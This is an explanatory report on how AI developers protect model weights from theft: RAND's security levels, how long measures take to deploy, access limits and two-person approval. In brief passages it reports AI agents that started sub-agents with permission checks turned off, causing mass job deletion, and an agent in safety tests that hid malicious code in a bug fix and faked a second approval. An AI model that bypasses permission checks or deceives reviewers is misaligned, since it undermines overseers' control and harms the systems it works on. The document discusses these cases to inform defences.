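# Protecting AI model weights: which security measures take months and which take years

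## Model weights, attackers and security levels

Model weights are the numbers that an artificial intelligence (AI) model acquires in training. A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, uses these numbers in a long series of multiplications and additions to predict text. Training gradually adjusts them using an enormous body of text. The weights are stored in files, and anyone who copies those files can run the model without its developer's permission or restrictions. Weight security is the part of information security that tries to prevent this. Some measures, such as cutting the number of employees with access, take a company months. Others depend on new chips, vetted staff or special buildings and take years.

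The files are large for a laptop but small for a data center. Companies rarely publish the size of their closed models, but open-weight models, which anyone may download, give an idea of the scale. The Chinese developer DeepSeek lists 1.6 trillion parameters (for present purposes, weights) for its V4-Pro model and stores most of them in four bits, or half a byte, each, which comes to about 800 gigabytes. The actual download is 865 gigabytes, according to 4o4-ai's *deepseek v4 almost on the frontier a fraction of the price*, partly because some of the parameters take up a full byte. At two bytes per parameter, a common format, the same model would fill 3.2 terabytes, which still fits on one ordinary hard drive. *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by Sella Nevo, Dan Lahav and colleagues at the research organization RAND that gave the field much of its vocabulary, also put the leading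 models of its day in the terabytes.

### What the weights give a thief

RAND chose to study the weights, rather than anything else an AI company might lose, because all the expensive inputs to a model end up in them. Training reportedly cost $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra. A rival who wants to reproduce such a model has to find the computing power, the data and the know-how to train it. A thief who has the weights needs only the computing power to run the model and its architecture, the plan of which numbers multiply which. In 2024, RAND priced that computing power at less than half a cent per thousand tokens (pieces of words). An engineer can memorize the architecture, many more employees need to know it than need access to the weights, and a thief may be able to infer it from the structure of the weights anyway.

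Once someone has the weights of an open model, running it takes almost no work. Hugging Face, the site that hosts V4-Pro, gives a one-line command that starts a server for it with free software. Someone who stole a closed model would have to write or steal the program that runs it, which takes good engineers but none of the original research. In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, RAND's sequel on the theft of training methods, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) also say that whoever holds the weight file can run the model, or train it further for new purposes, with no research and development of their own.

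The developer's safeguards give little protection after a theft. Many are built into the weights, and a thief could remove them and share an unrestricted version, as *AI Security Priorities* (2026) points out. A thief would also not face the legal and commercial pressures that restrain a company.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. RAND, however, counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently, citing a Meta model in 2023 and a Mistral model that came out in early 2024. The lack of known cases since then is weaker evidence of security than it looks, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that the vast majority of top-end state attacks they knew of had never become public.

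### Where the copies are

A company uses its model weights all day, so it cannot just lock them away. RAND distinguished five places where weights need protection: the cluster of machines that trains the model, the systems where researchers work on the finished model (for instance, to fine-tune it, which means training it a little further), the servers that run it for the company's own staff, the servers that run it for paying customers over the internet, and the premises of customers who run it themselves. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) gives a similar list of systems that need direct access to the weights, and adds interpretability research, in which people study a model's inner workings.

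Most of these uses don't require anyone to read the whole weight file. An employee who asks the model a question needs only the answer. RAND considers weights easier to defend than architecture or training data largely because a company can give people access through an interface that resists copying. The size of the files also helps, because a transfer of terabytes is easier to notice than a leaked paragraph. But these protections cover only the copies that the company knows about and guards, so an attacker can bypass them by stealing a forgotten copy from a poorly protected machine.

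### Attackers and attack vectors

RAND sorted attackers into five classes of operational capacity (OC), according to what they can spend on a single operation. Each class can do everything that the classes below it can.

| Class | Typical attackers | People | Time | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OC1 | Amateurs | 1, with limited expertise | Days | Up to $1,000 |
| OC2 | Professional hackers looking for easy targets | 1, broadly capable | Weeks | Up to $10,000 |
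| OC3 | Cybercrime syndicates; insiders | 10 experienced professionals | Months | Up to $1 million |
| OC4 | Leading state agencies, standard operations | 100, in several professions | A year | Up to $10 million |
| OC5 | The most capable states, top-priority operations | 1,000, years ahead of public knowledge | Years | Up to $1 billion |

The figures in the OC3 row do not fit insiders. A disgruntled researcher has no team or million-dollar budget, but already has a login. RAND grouped insiders with the other attackers in OC3 because defending against either costs about the same, though the defenses only partly overlap.

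The budgets for OC4 and OC5 also leave out most of what makes a state dangerous, such as the taps on communication lines and the stock of software flaws unknown to the software's makers that its intelligence service has already paid for. With these in place, one more operation costs the service far less than it would cost a newcomer. The top cyber powers can each run more than 100 OC4 operations a year. OC5 covers only such a state's few highest-priority operations.

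RAND listed nine categories of attack containing 38 attack vectors, which are distinct steps that bring an intruder closer to the weights. Four of the categories involve ordinary computer security: running unauthorized code, abusing someone's credentials, breaking the access control system, and going around it. The vectors in these four can be mundane. The intruders who broke into the password manager LastPass began with a flaw in media software on an employee's personal computer, and a patch had been available for more than two years.

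Three more categories cover the supply chain (tampering with things the company buys), human intelligence (bribery, extortion, placing an agent among the job candidates) and physical access (ranging from a planted device to an armed break-in and a military takeover). An eighth covers wiretaps, reading signals that equipment gives off by accident, and getting into networks that have no connection to the outside world.

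The last category is specific to AI, and one of its vectors is distillation, in which an attacker asks a model huge numbers of questions and trains another model on the answers. US security agencies warned in September 2026 that six China-based companies had done this on a large scale to Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok, as reported in eSecurity Planet's *NSA, FBI, CISA Warn of Industrial-Scale AI Model Distillation Attacks* (2026). Securing the weights doesn't prevent distillation, because the attacker never needs access to the files, so the developer has to monitor its customers instead.

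The categories are separate routes to the same files, so a company with flawless software can still lose its weights to a bribed technician.

### The five security levels

RAND matched each class of attacker with a security level (SL) of the same number. The levels are cumulative, and each has a benchmark listing the measures RAND considered roughly the minimum for that level.

SL1 should stop amateurs, using measures like multifactor authentication and a log of who opened what. SL2 is meant to stop opportunistic professionals. The weights stay on servers and never go onto laptops, and guards control entry to the data center. SL2 does not account for insiders, although RAND calls them one of the biggest risks to a system at that level.

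SL3 is meant to stop insiders and organized crime. It calls for multi-party authorization, which means two or more people must approve a sensitive action, and authorized users can reach the weights only through software that makes them hard to copy. SL4 is meant to stop the standard operations of states. At this level, RAND no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the critical points. It calls for hardware that limits how fast data can leave, and for confidential computing, which protects data during processing even from the machine's own operator. At SL5, any weights not in production use are kept on a completely isolated network, under protection equivalent to what the US government requires for its most closely held secrets. The number of independent layers of defense rises from two at SL3 to four at SL4 and eight at SL5.

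RAND makes a much weaker claim for SL5 than for the lower levels. A system at SL1 to SL4 "can likely thwart" its attackers, while an SL5 system "could plausibly be claimed to thwart" most of them.

Other researchers now use the levels as shorthand. *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (2025), for example, describes a scheme for getting from SL3 to SL4 by making covert exfiltration (moving data out without permission) take days to years instead of the minutes or hours it takes now.

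### How RAND arrived at them

The levels are based mainly on interviews. RAND interviewed 32 experts according to its methods chapter, or 31 according to its conclusion. The 32 were 14 senior people at leading AI companies (eight of them in information security), six government national security staff, six security industry specialists, four independent AI experts who had worked at leading AI companies, and two authorities on insider threats.

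In outline, RAND listed an attack vector if it found evidence of the vector's use in a real attack, if several experts vouched for secret cases, or if most of those who commented thought it new but likely. The experts then scored each vector from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on the chance that a single operation using that vector would get closer to the weights at an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND put measures that block a vector into the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1 on it. Eight vectors scored 1 for OC1 to OC3 and higher for OC4 or OC5, so defenses aimed at those eight belong at SL4 or above. Finally, RAND adjusted the lists over several rounds of comment.

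This is a sensible way to pool what experts know, but the resulting scores are still opinions. Most of the experts commented on fewer than half of the vectors. Some gave ranges or remarks instead of numbers, and RAND describes the published scores as a conceptual "center of mass" rather than a mathematical average.

The experts also largely agreed on SL1 and SL2 and quibbled over details of SL3, but they disagreed about the basics of SL4 and SL5. Some held that the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, including OC5. Others held that no system could seriously obstruct an OC5 operation. The slow and costly measures above SL3 would be unnecessary if the first group is right, and wasted at least against OC5 if the second is. The case for SL5 therefore assumes that SL3 is not enough and that stronger defenses can seriously obstruct OC5.

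Within SL4 and SL5, the experts disagreed most about the measures that reduce productivity the most. They argued over how few people should have access to the weights (some said the low tens) and whether limits on output do any good. They agreed that confidential computing and sound, modern basic infrastructure are valuable.

Experts' differing experience probably explains part of the split. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues put similar questions to 20 experts about protecting training methods. Some of those with a background in conventional cybersecurity doubted that measures such as shielded rooms were worth the money, while most of those with a background in intelligence thought them essential for defending against states. Much of the evidence that might settle the disagreement is classified.

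Nobody has tested the levels by building systems to SL3 and SL4, having the matching attackers try to break in, and counting how often they succeed. Known incidents can't replace such a test because so many never come to light. RAND called its benchmarks a rough tool for calibration, not a complete standard or a compliance regime, and expected to correct them. *Securing AI Model Weights*, from Lahav's security company Irregular, similarly describes them as "preliminary" systems that "roughly achieve" each level. The scores date from 2024, and RAND warned that some attacks might become much easier with time. SL4 is therefore best read as an estimate by well-placed experts of the security needed against that level's attackers, and such estimates become less certain at each higher level.

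RAND wrote in 2024 that achieving SL5 was "currently not possible". Some of the necessary equipment did not exist, and a company would probably need help from the national security community to put every measure in place. Nevo's later essay, *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, said that no existing facility could both make full use of a leading model and defend it against the most capable states. SL5 was still a goal in March 2026. Thiergart and colleagues, members of a nonprofit task force set up to reach it, aim for 2028 or 2029 and want developers to be able to switch to SL5 within six months of deciding to. Only a developer that already had the right buildings and chips could switch that quickly, so their first draft deals mostly with the requirements that take years to prepare.

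## What makes a security measure quick or slow to deploy

The lead time of a security measure is the time from the decision to adopt it until it works in practice, which may be long after a company switches it on. Time spent debating the measure before the decision does not count. A measure is quick if its lead time is up to about a year, and slow if it is longer.

### Where the time goes

Lead time can include six kinds of work: design, procurement, construction, staffing, migration and testing.

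Designing a security measure means deciding exactly what it should do. This takes a few meetings for a rule about who may open the weights, but years for a chip. Thiergart and colleagues warn that customers must ask for security features before tapeout, when the chip's maker sends the finished design to the factory. Customers who ask later have to wait for another chip.

Procurement includes choosing suppliers, signing contracts and waiting for deliveries. Construction includes walls, shielding and cabling, some of which is hard to add later. Thiergart and colleagues want builders to plan from the start for shielding against stray electronic signals, as far as is practical.

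Staffing means finding people, checking their backgrounds and training them. Money speeds up hiring, but experience takes time to build. RAND's SL4, for example, calls for a security team that has dealt with state attackers.

It is easy to overlook migration, which means moving ongoing work to the new system. Under the task force's draft standard, nobody could write and run code interactively inside a weight enclave (an isolated part of the network that holds the weights). All code would have to pass testing and be cryptographically signed before it ran there. A developer could finish such an enclave on schedule and then find that its researchers' everyday tools don't work inside it.

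Testing comes last and is the hardest to schedule, because a failure sends the work back to an earlier stage. Thiergart and colleagues want developers to test a sample of AI chips before accepting a delivery, for instance to confirm that the chips reject unsigned firmware (the built-in software that starts a device). At SL4, RAND also expects tests in which people and automated programs try to smuggle the weights out.

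Few measures involve all six. Removing an employee's access to the weights, for example, requires no construction and almost no procurement. Quick measures mostly change software, permissions and working habits that the company already controls, while slow ones usually depend on a factory, a building or a pool of suitable people.

### Switched on, effective, or ready to activate

An administrator might switch on multi-party authorization in a day, but it becomes effective only when the approvers read what they approve and the rule covers every copy of the weights, including forgotten ones. This is why RAND calls gathering all copies onto a few monitored systems a prerequisite for many other controls. RAND also generally advises companies to have "mature and effective" controls at one security level before they spend heavily on the next.

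A measure can also be ready to activate without protecting anything yet. A developer might build a shielded room and vet the people who will work in it, but keep its models on ordinary servers. The SL5 Task Force, the nonprofit group behind the draft standard, calls this "optionality". Nevo uses the same term in an essay for the Institute for Progress (IFP), a think tank, and recommends developing the tools for SL5 even if nobody deploys all of them immediately. Strong security slows research, and optionality lets a developer put off that slowdown until its models are valuable or dangerous enough to justify it. IFP argues that having the option doesn't in itself slow AI progress.

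Developing the ability to operate at SL5 takes years. According to the newsletter AI Lab Watch, compressing the work into less than a couple of years would probably be prohibitively expensive. The ability also needs upkeep, because background checks go out of date and developers replace their chips. The defenses help only if the developer activates them before a serious attempt at theft, because it can't recall a stolen copy. If activation takes six months, the developer must decide to start at least six months before the attempt.

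### Two published lists

RAND (2024) picked out eight urgent priorities for leading AI companies:

- write a security plan aimed specifically at theft of the weights
- centralize all copies of the weights on a limited number of controlled, monitored systems
- reduce the number of people with access
- harden the interfaces through which people and programs use the model, so that they can't extract the weights
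- set up insider threat programs, which look for employees who might steal or leak
- invest in several layers of defense, so that one failure is not fatal
- hire outside experts to attack the system as a realistic adversary would
- adopt confidential computing

RAND judged that most of these eight measures were feasible "within about a year given prioritization". It didn't say which ones might take longer, but it described confidential computing as harder than the rest and not ready for production use in mid-2024. The other seven need no new inventions, and a company can start on all of them with its current staff and suppliers.

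The condition about prioritization matters. *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn* (Faisal, 2026) reports that the two companies were at or just below SL3 two and a half years later. It relays a *Financial Times* story that cites two people familiar with the matter. Anthropic disputes the assessments and says that RAND made them without access to its internal systems. Even if the ratings are right, they don't refute the one-year estimate, because SL3 contains many more measures than RAND's eight, and nobody outside the companies knows when they decided to adopt each one or how much effort they put into it. The ratings do suggest that a short lead time is a poor guide to when a measure will be in place.

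The task force's draft standard, version 0.1 of March 2026, collects requirements that a developer must plan years in advance. Thiergart and colleagues group these as building facilities, procuring hardware and developing the organization's capabilities, and they say a developer can't add them at short notice. They wrote the standard mainly for an AI company approaching fully automated AI research, whose models would be worth more for internal research than for sales to customers. They cite OpenAI's expectation of automated researchers by 2028, which helps explain why the target for SL5 is 2028 or 2029.

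That target was between just under two and just under four years away when the draft was published. The six-month activation goal covers only the final stage. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, a web page by the SL5 Task Force introducing the project, gives a range of three to six months for activation, so the draft uses the slower end. The page also says that on the default path, SL5 will probably not arrive before AI can automate AI research.

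Neither list covers every measure or gives a lead time in months for each item. RAND left out measures that companies had already adopted fully, and the draft leaves out many controls that SL5 needs but that take less preparation. A measure may therefore be missing from the draft because it is quick to deploy or because the task force has not reached it yet.

The lists also overlap. Insider threat programs and the ideas behind confidential computing appear in both, but at different strengths. A company can probably set up a program within a year that detects a researcher downloading unusual files. The draft calls for a program that could cope with a state spending years recruiting someone, and it expresses doubt that private vetting can achieve this without government help. Similarly, switching on the protections in chips that a company already owns takes much less time than getting a manufacturer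 to design stronger ones. An estimate of lead time therefore needs to specify which attacker the measure has to stop.

### The five-year estimate

RAND wrote that developing, implementing and deploying the critical measures against the most capable attackers "may take significant time (e.g., five years)". People often quote this as saying that adequate security would take five years, which is firmer than the original wording. RAND gave three examples of work to begin soon: physical limits on the bandwidth between the weights and the outside world, special hardware that runs a model without releasing its weights, and completely isolated networks for training and research.

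The estimate thus applies to defenses against the most capable states, not to the eight urgent priorities. It covers the time needed both to invent the measures and to put them into use. RAND published no schedule to support it, and the "e.g." means five years is an example of a long time.

Later accounts omit some of this detail. SecurityWeek's *AI Weights*, an article based on a conversation with Nevo and Lahav, reported that deploying the necessary measures could take five years. It kept two of the examples, special hardware and isolated networks, but omitted the bandwidth limits and the "e.g." A summary of *AI companies are not on track to secure model weights* gives "5 years of R&D" for SL5, although the estimate covered the whole process, not only research and development. This makes the obstacle sound more scientific than RAND thought it was. RAND said that much of what SL5 requires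 still needed to be developed, but that it had avoided solutions that depend on novel research.

Later figures are shorter, partly because they start later. In *Security*, a May talk, Thiergart (2025) described the task force's mission as giving US companies the option of deploying SL5 within three years, ideally sooner. The IFP essay calls for a national effort over two to three years. According to the essay, if national security depended on these defenses tomorrow, the country would still be years away from having them. Five years from RAND's report is 2029, and three years from Thiergart's talk is 2028, so the dates roughly agree.

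The agreement is weak evidence, however. Nevo led the RAND study and wrote the IFP essay, and the task force takes its definition of SL5 from RAND. The task force's date is also a goal, and people set goals partly by when they need something. "Several years" is a fair reading of all these sources, but none supports a precise number.

### A worked example

Suppose a developer wants a weight enclave that needs a shielded room, vetted custodians, and rules about who may approve access. In this invented example, the room takes 24 months, vetting the custodians takes 9, and introducing the rules takes 1.

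The three jobs take 34 months if done one after another but 24 if done in parallel, because building the room takes 24 months and the other two jobs finish before then. Cutting construction to 18 months would bring the opening forward by six months. Cutting vetting from 9 months to 3 would make no difference to the opening date, and the developer could start vetting as late as month 15 and still open on time.

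The developer can apply the access rules to its existing servers from month 1, which gives it 23 months of added protection before the room is ready. Custodians vetted by month 9 can work on those servers too. A developer that waits until the enclave opens to introduce everything gets the same enclave, but its weights are easier to steal in the meantime. RAND similarly advises companies that must climb several security levels within a few years to identify the higher-level measures that can't be done quickly, and to start on them while still implementing the lower levels.

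A developer can start moving the models in and testing the result only when the room exists. If this work takes another 4 months (also an invented figure), a developer starting from nothing needs 28 months, while one with the room, custodians and rules ready needs 4. The second developer would meet the task force's six-month goal. The first would finish in April 2029 if it started in December 2026, but a year's delay would make it miss the 2028–2029 target.

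Real projects allow less parallel work than this. IFP proposes a feasibility study for a highly secure data center, then small pilot facilities, then full-scale construction. Each stage is meant to solve problems for the next, so running all three at once would lose much of that benefit.

### Hard cases

How quickly a developer can deploy a measure can depend on who owns the data center. A developer that owns its data center can bring in more guards, search for hidden devices or install equipment on the outgoing cables whenever it likes. One that rents must persuade the owner, perhaps renegotiate a contract, and consider other tenants. The difference is greater at SL4, where hardware protections may, according to RAND, change how data centers are set up. The SL5 Task Force includes both AI developers and companies that rent out data center space.

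At the lower security levels, renting data center space can be faster than building it. RAND says organizations get a variety of protections by using modern platforms and cloud providers, and it counts the providers' data centers as the physical security for SL1. A developer that builds its own site has to create these protections itself, so moving out of rented space to gain control could add construction time to a measure that would otherwise be quick.

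Some quick measures also rely on slow ones. The software for multi-party authorization is quick to install, but the draft standard requires at least one approver of an operation on the weights to be a custodian with the highest level of vetting. In the worked example, two ordinary employees could approve requests from month 1, and a vetted custodian could replace one of them in month 9. The early version stops a dishonest employee from acting alone, but it does less against a foreign agency that can bribe two people or take over two accounts. Thiergart and colleagues value the two-person rule partly because private vetting is unreliable against such agencies, so postponing the rule until the vetting is complete would be a mistake.

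A few measures have no predictable lead time. The draft requires developers to hold all data from outside in a separate staging area and screen it for attacks, such as training text written to corrupt a model. The staging area is an ordinary engineering project that a developer can schedule. But Thiergart and colleagues say that the best available screening is not good enough against sophisticated attackers, and that reliable detection remains an open research problem.

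## Cutting the number of people and programs that can reach the weights

A developer can start limiting access to the weights immediately. The first step is to find and delete stray copies, because requiring approval for access doesn't protect a copy the developer has forgotten. The developer then moves the remaining copies to a few controlled places and removes permanent permissions. After that, it gives researchers tools that use the weights without exposing the files, and requires a second person's approval for any direct access that remains.

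### Stray copies and central storage

Ordinary work produces many copies of the weights. Training software saves them at intervals in case a machine fails, a researcher copies a finished model to another server to experiment on it, and a backup program then copies that server. From SL2 upward, RAND recommends that all these copies meet the same security requirements. The developer can either block unapproved copying or regularly search its network for copies that break the rules.

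A search for copies of the weights will miss many of them if it looks only for files identical to the original. Storing the weights in fewer bits changes the whole file, yet RAND notes that 4-bit versions still perform decently. The search therefore has to cover any large file of unknown purpose, as well as fine-tuned versions, which a thief might value as much as the original. Large amounts of data can end up in the wrong place. RAND's list of past accidents includes a 2023 case in which Microsoft's AI researchers exposed 38 terabytes of confidential data, more than 40 times the size of DeepSeek's V4-Pro.

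Encryption makes it easier to clean up old copies of the weights. RAND's SL2 calls for encrypted storage, with the keys in a central key management system. If a developer destroys the key to an old version, every encrypted copy of that version becomes unreadable, including copies that nobody has found. Copies that someone has decrypted and saved elsewhere remain usable.

At SL3, the weights sit in a small number of centrally managed locations, perhaps one each for training, research and production, and employees can't simply make another copy. The machines that store them do not run less secure software. When a developer has a good reason to copy the full weights, for example to set up a new data center, RAND wants several people to approve the copy, including a senior executive such as the head of information security. In its February 2026 risk report, Anthropic described rules in its cloud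 systems that block anyone from writing weights to storage outside its security perimeter. Rules like these stop new stray copies from appearing after the search.

A first search probably takes weeks. Moving every team to central storage takes longer, because each team's scripts are written to load the weights from the old location.

### Permissions that expire

Under the principle of least privilege, each person or program gets only the access that its job requires. RAND's *Baseline Security Controls*, a list of basic measures for AI systems, applies the principle to cloud accounts and sensitive data, and recommends tying permissions to roles. Even so, a model's whole development team may have access at SL2. At SL3, nobody has persistent access, and people have to renew their permissions periodically.

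If a researcher needs the weights for two four-hour sessions a month, permanent permission lets anyone who steals the researcher's login reach them during any of the month's 720 hours. Permission that expires after each session reduces this to 8 hours. An intruder could still wait for a session or request one in the researcher's name, so expiry is most useful when a request requires something the intruder lacks, such as a physical security key or a colleague's agreement. Anthropic makes privileged cloud users log in again every hour, accepts only company devices that it has approved, and rejects sensitive operations from outside approved network locations. These measures make a stolen password or session token (the file that keeps a user logged in) of little use on the thief's own computer.

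Programs' access to the weights also needs to be cut. The software that serves customers has to load the weights, and backup and monitoring tools may be able to read them too. Software accounts tend to keep old permissions because removing one may break something that nobody remembers. RAND recommends that the security team track access by services and processes as well as people, and at SL3 it allows no third-party service to reach the weights.

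AI agents, which carry out long tasks on their own, complicate this further. ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary of the company's second risk report, describes a case in which an employee gave an agent an open-ended task on a cluster with very sensitive resources. Old instructions led the agent to start other agents with their permission checks turned off, and one of those deleted a large number of jobs. Nobody stole any weights, but carefully limiting employees' permissions achieves little if their agents can start other agents with fewer restrictions. Anthropic has since added controls that would very likely have prevented the bypass.

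### Tools that use the weights without exposing them

SL3 bans direct read access to the weights even for authorized users, so researchers have to use software that performs a limited set of operations on them. The simplest such interface accepts text and returns text. Fine-tuning requires more, because it runs text through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and passes the error back through the layers to work out how each weight should change. RAND suggests giving trusted researchers one function for each direction, while the weights these functions use stay on the server. The forward function accepts text already converted into numbers and returns the output of the last layer. The backward function accepts the error at the last layer and returns the corresponding error at the input.

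Such functions are easy to get wrong. RAND gives the example of code that returns a single weight. By calling it a million times per second, a thief could read all 1.6 trillion parameters of V4-Pro in under three weeks. RAND also warns against letting users supply their own formula for the error and see the result, since an engineer can choose formulas whose results reveal the weights. Even an interface for paying customers can leak part of a model. RAND cites *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*, a 2024 paper in which Carlini, Paleka and colleagues recovered part of a commercial model this way. The security team therefore has to review each function for what someone could extract by using it many times.

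Some research doesn't fit into fixed functions, so RAND offers two more flexible arrangements, each with a limit on the number of people.

| Type of access | What the user can do | What hinders copying | RAND's limit at SL3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewed functions | Run or fine-tune the model | The functions never return the weights | Trusted researchers, no number given |
| Any code, limited output | Run any experiment on the server | A cap on how much data comes out | 100 people |
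| Isolated room | Work freely with the weights | No network connection, and no storage devices in or out | 50 people |
| Permission to copy | Create a new full copy | Approval by several people for each copy | 20 people |

The isolated room suits the most unusual work, but it costs more and is hard to extend to many researchers.

Being able to use a model does not give someone access to its weights. In April 2026, contractors at data-labeling companies exploited a flaw to obtain a key to several Anthropic models, including Mythos Preview, which they could use for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, nobody accessed the weights. Roughly 50,000 people at outside vendors had used Anthropic's models over the previous year, hundreds of times as many as RAND would allow to access the weights.

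Building the interfaces is the slowest step. RAND says many existing workflows, including popular software for debugging and interpretability research, give users the full weights, so they satisfy none of RAND's options. A developer has to rewrite those tools, move the work to an isolated room or suspend it temporarily. The developer also has to protect the interface's code, because an engineer who can change that code can make the interface return the weights. RAND treats such a change as a sensitive action that at least two people must approve.

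### How multi-party authorization works

A developer can enforce multi-party authorization through an approval workflow or by splitting a key, and Thiergart and colleagues accept either. In a workflow, the storage system releases the weights only after an approval service confirms that two authorized people have agreed. Those people never handle the decryption key, and the service can set conditions on the permission, such as which files it covers and when it expires.

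In a key split, the developer encrypts the weights and divides the key so that no one person can decrypt them. A standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, hides the key in a straight line. Suppose the key is the number 7. The developer picks a random slope, such as 3, and draws the line y = 7 + 3x. It gives three custodians one point each on the line, at (1, 10), (2, 13) and (3, 16). Any two custodians can draw the line through their points and follow it back to x = 0, where its height is 7. One custodian alone can't find the key this way, because lines of every slope pass through a single point. Real systems use very large numbers and a form of remainder arithmetic that ensures a single point reveals nothing about the key.

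Because the split relies on mathematics, an administrator can't override it by changing a setting. But when the custodians combine their shares, the whole key exists on one machine, and whoever controls that machine at that moment can copy it. A split key also can't control each use of a running model, since the server needs the decrypted weights continuously. It works best for rare events, such as starting a new server or restoring a backup, while a workflow is more practical for everyday requests.

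Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes a workflow of this kind. Suppose a researcher has to find out why one layer of a model returns nonsense after a hardware fault, and no existing interface shows enough detail. She opens a request, proves her identity with a physical security key, and writes a justification, which in a well-designed system would name the model, the layer and the time she needs.

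A second person has to approve at the time of the request, so she can't collect approvals in advance. A careful approver checks that the fault is real, that the job needs the weights themselves and that four hours is reasonable. If he agrees, the system grants access and withdraws it when the time runs out. The log records both their user accounts, the justification, the files and the start and end times. RAND's SL2 requires a log that people can add to but not edit, so neither of them can remove the entry later.

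### What a second approver does not stop

Two people who collude can approve each other's requests. Thiergart and colleagues' draft standard repeats US government advice to rotate the approvers, so that a thief can't count on an accomplice being on duty. Rotation makes collusion harder to arrange, but it also gives more people the power to approve requests. For physical access at SL4, RAND assumes that two people may collude, so it wants guards and electronic systems to prevent any pair from reaching the machines without further approval.

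Approvers are probably careless more often than they collude. An approver who sees dozens of legitimate requests a week may stop reading them, and a junior employee may hesitate to refuse a senior colleague. The software then records two approvals although only one person has thought about the request. Good interfaces help by reducing the number of requests, which is another reason to build them first. Anthropic reported in 2025 that it was using Claude to help review routine code changes, especially in less sensitive files. This leaves human reviewers more time for important changes, but an attacker may look for malicious changes that the AI reviewer misses.

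An attacker can also supply both approvals. In July 2026, during tests by the UK AI Security Institute, an AI agent tried to plant malicious code in an open-source project. According to ai.rud.is, it hid the code inside a genuine bug fix and used a second account to fake an approval. Strangers can open accounts on such projects, but a company can tie each account to a known employee and a physical key, so an intruder would have to take over two employees' devices or the approval service itself. At SL4, RAND requires a delay of at least 24 hours before a change to the interface code takes effect, so that an attacker who controls several devices can't propose and approve a change overnight.

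Administrators may be able to bypass multi-party authorization. Many code systems let an administrator force a change through in an emergency, and someone with direct control of the storage servers may not need the approval service. RAND calls it critical that nobody can bypass authorization through such features, another route to the files or a known flaw. Developers keep emergency routes because a faulty approval service could otherwise take a product offline. An emergency route is less risky if it requires two people and alerts the security team.

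### What developers have disclosed

Anthropic has published the most detailed account of the sources discussed here. In May 2025, it first applied its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) protections, a stronger set for more dangerous models, to Claude Opus 4. It listed the approval workflow among more than 100 new security controls. It also required additional reviews for some changes to sensitive code, and cryptographic signatures that show who made each change. Employee devices run only approved software. At the time, 5.2 percent of Anthropic's employees worked in security or related roles, near the bottom of the 5 to 10 percent range it had expected to need.

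Anthropic discussed two-party control in a July 2023 post, 22 months before the 2025 report. It did not say when it decided to build the system or when the system first worked, so the 22 months do not measure how long the work took. The work was also unfinished at the time of the report, which listed "resolving and reducing exceptions and bypasses to our controls" among the next steps.

Anthropic excludes "sophisticated insiders" from the threats that ASL-3 covers. It defines them as people who have persistent access to systems that process the weights or can request temporary access. These are the people who use the approval workflow. The approval rule makes theft harder for them, but Anthropic does not claim that its security as a whole would stop them. ASL-3 also excludes states that target the company specifically.

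The February 2026 risk report kept both exclusions. It listed ten notable controls, including approval by a second employee, hourly logins and the restrictions on storage. For public safety reasons, Anthropic withheld part of its description of the approval rule. The August 2026 report listed the same ten controls. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic blacked out caveats on six of them without saying which six, so outsiders can't tell whether the exceptions of 2025 still exist. Secrecy about weak points is reasonable, but it leaves readers with little evidence of how well the controls work. Publishing the number of people who can request access and the share of requests that approvers refuse would give readers more information than another list of controls.

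OpenAI and Google DeepMind have both committed to protecting their weights. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, found such commitments in 11 of the 12 company policies it compared. OpenAI's policy requires "appropriate security controls" during development for models that reach its "High" level of dangerous capability. Google DeepMind's policy also uses capability levels to decide when a model needs more protection. These commitments are promises about outcomes, which are weaker evidence than a description of who can open the files and how.

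### How many people should keep access

RAND's experts disagreed over how few people should have access to the weights. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless access is cut to the low tens of people, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, infeasible or unjustified.

The risk of theft rises with the number of people who have access to the weights. Suppose each person has a 0.5 percent chance per year of trying to steal the weights or losing control of their account, and that each case is independent of the others. Both assumptions are invented for illustration. The chance of at least one case in a year is then 39 percent with 100 people and 10 percent with 20. If a theft requires two compromised people, the chance falls to 9 percent with 100 people and 0.5 percent with 20. On these numbers, a two-person rule for 100 people gives about as much protection as cutting the group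 to 20 without the rule, and doing both gives far more protection than either alone.

Real compromises are not independent. A flaw in the company's laptops could expose everyone at once, and a foreign agency that has recruited one employee may ask that person to suggest another. An agency that knows who is in a small group can also concentrate on its most vulnerable members. A smaller group is still easier to screen and watch, but the benefit against a state is less certain than it would be if compromises were independent.

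RAND responds to the dispute by arguing that better interfaces ease the trade-off between security and productivity. A researcher who can run and fine-tune a model through reviewed functions loses little by giving up direct access to the weight file. RAND's SL3 benchmark follows this reasoning, allowing 20 people to copy the weights and up to 100 to run their own code under an output cap. A company can therefore realistically limit copying, the most dangerous permission, to the low tens of people, even if hundreds work with the model every day.

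Interfaces that let staff work with the weights without direct access take months to build, but a developer can withdraw permissions in days. A developer short of time can immediately cut the number of people with direct access to the low tens, accept slower research for a while, and let people back in through each interface as it passes review. It should count everyone who can change the interface code or administer the approval service as having access to the weights, because either group could give itself the files.

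## Limiting how fast data can leave the data center

An attacker who gets past the access controls still has to get the weights out of the data center. Karvonen (2024) points out in *Using an LLM perplexity filter to detect weight exfiltration* that weights can leave either physically, for example on a hard drive, or through the internet connection. An egress limit slows theft through the connection by capping how much data can leave a system in a given time. Weights are far larger than most things worth stealing, and sending several terabytes under a cap can take long enough for the developer to notice. No usable cap would delay the theft of something as short as a password.

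### How long a theft takes

The basic calculation is a single division:

time to steal = file size ÷ outbound rate available to the thief

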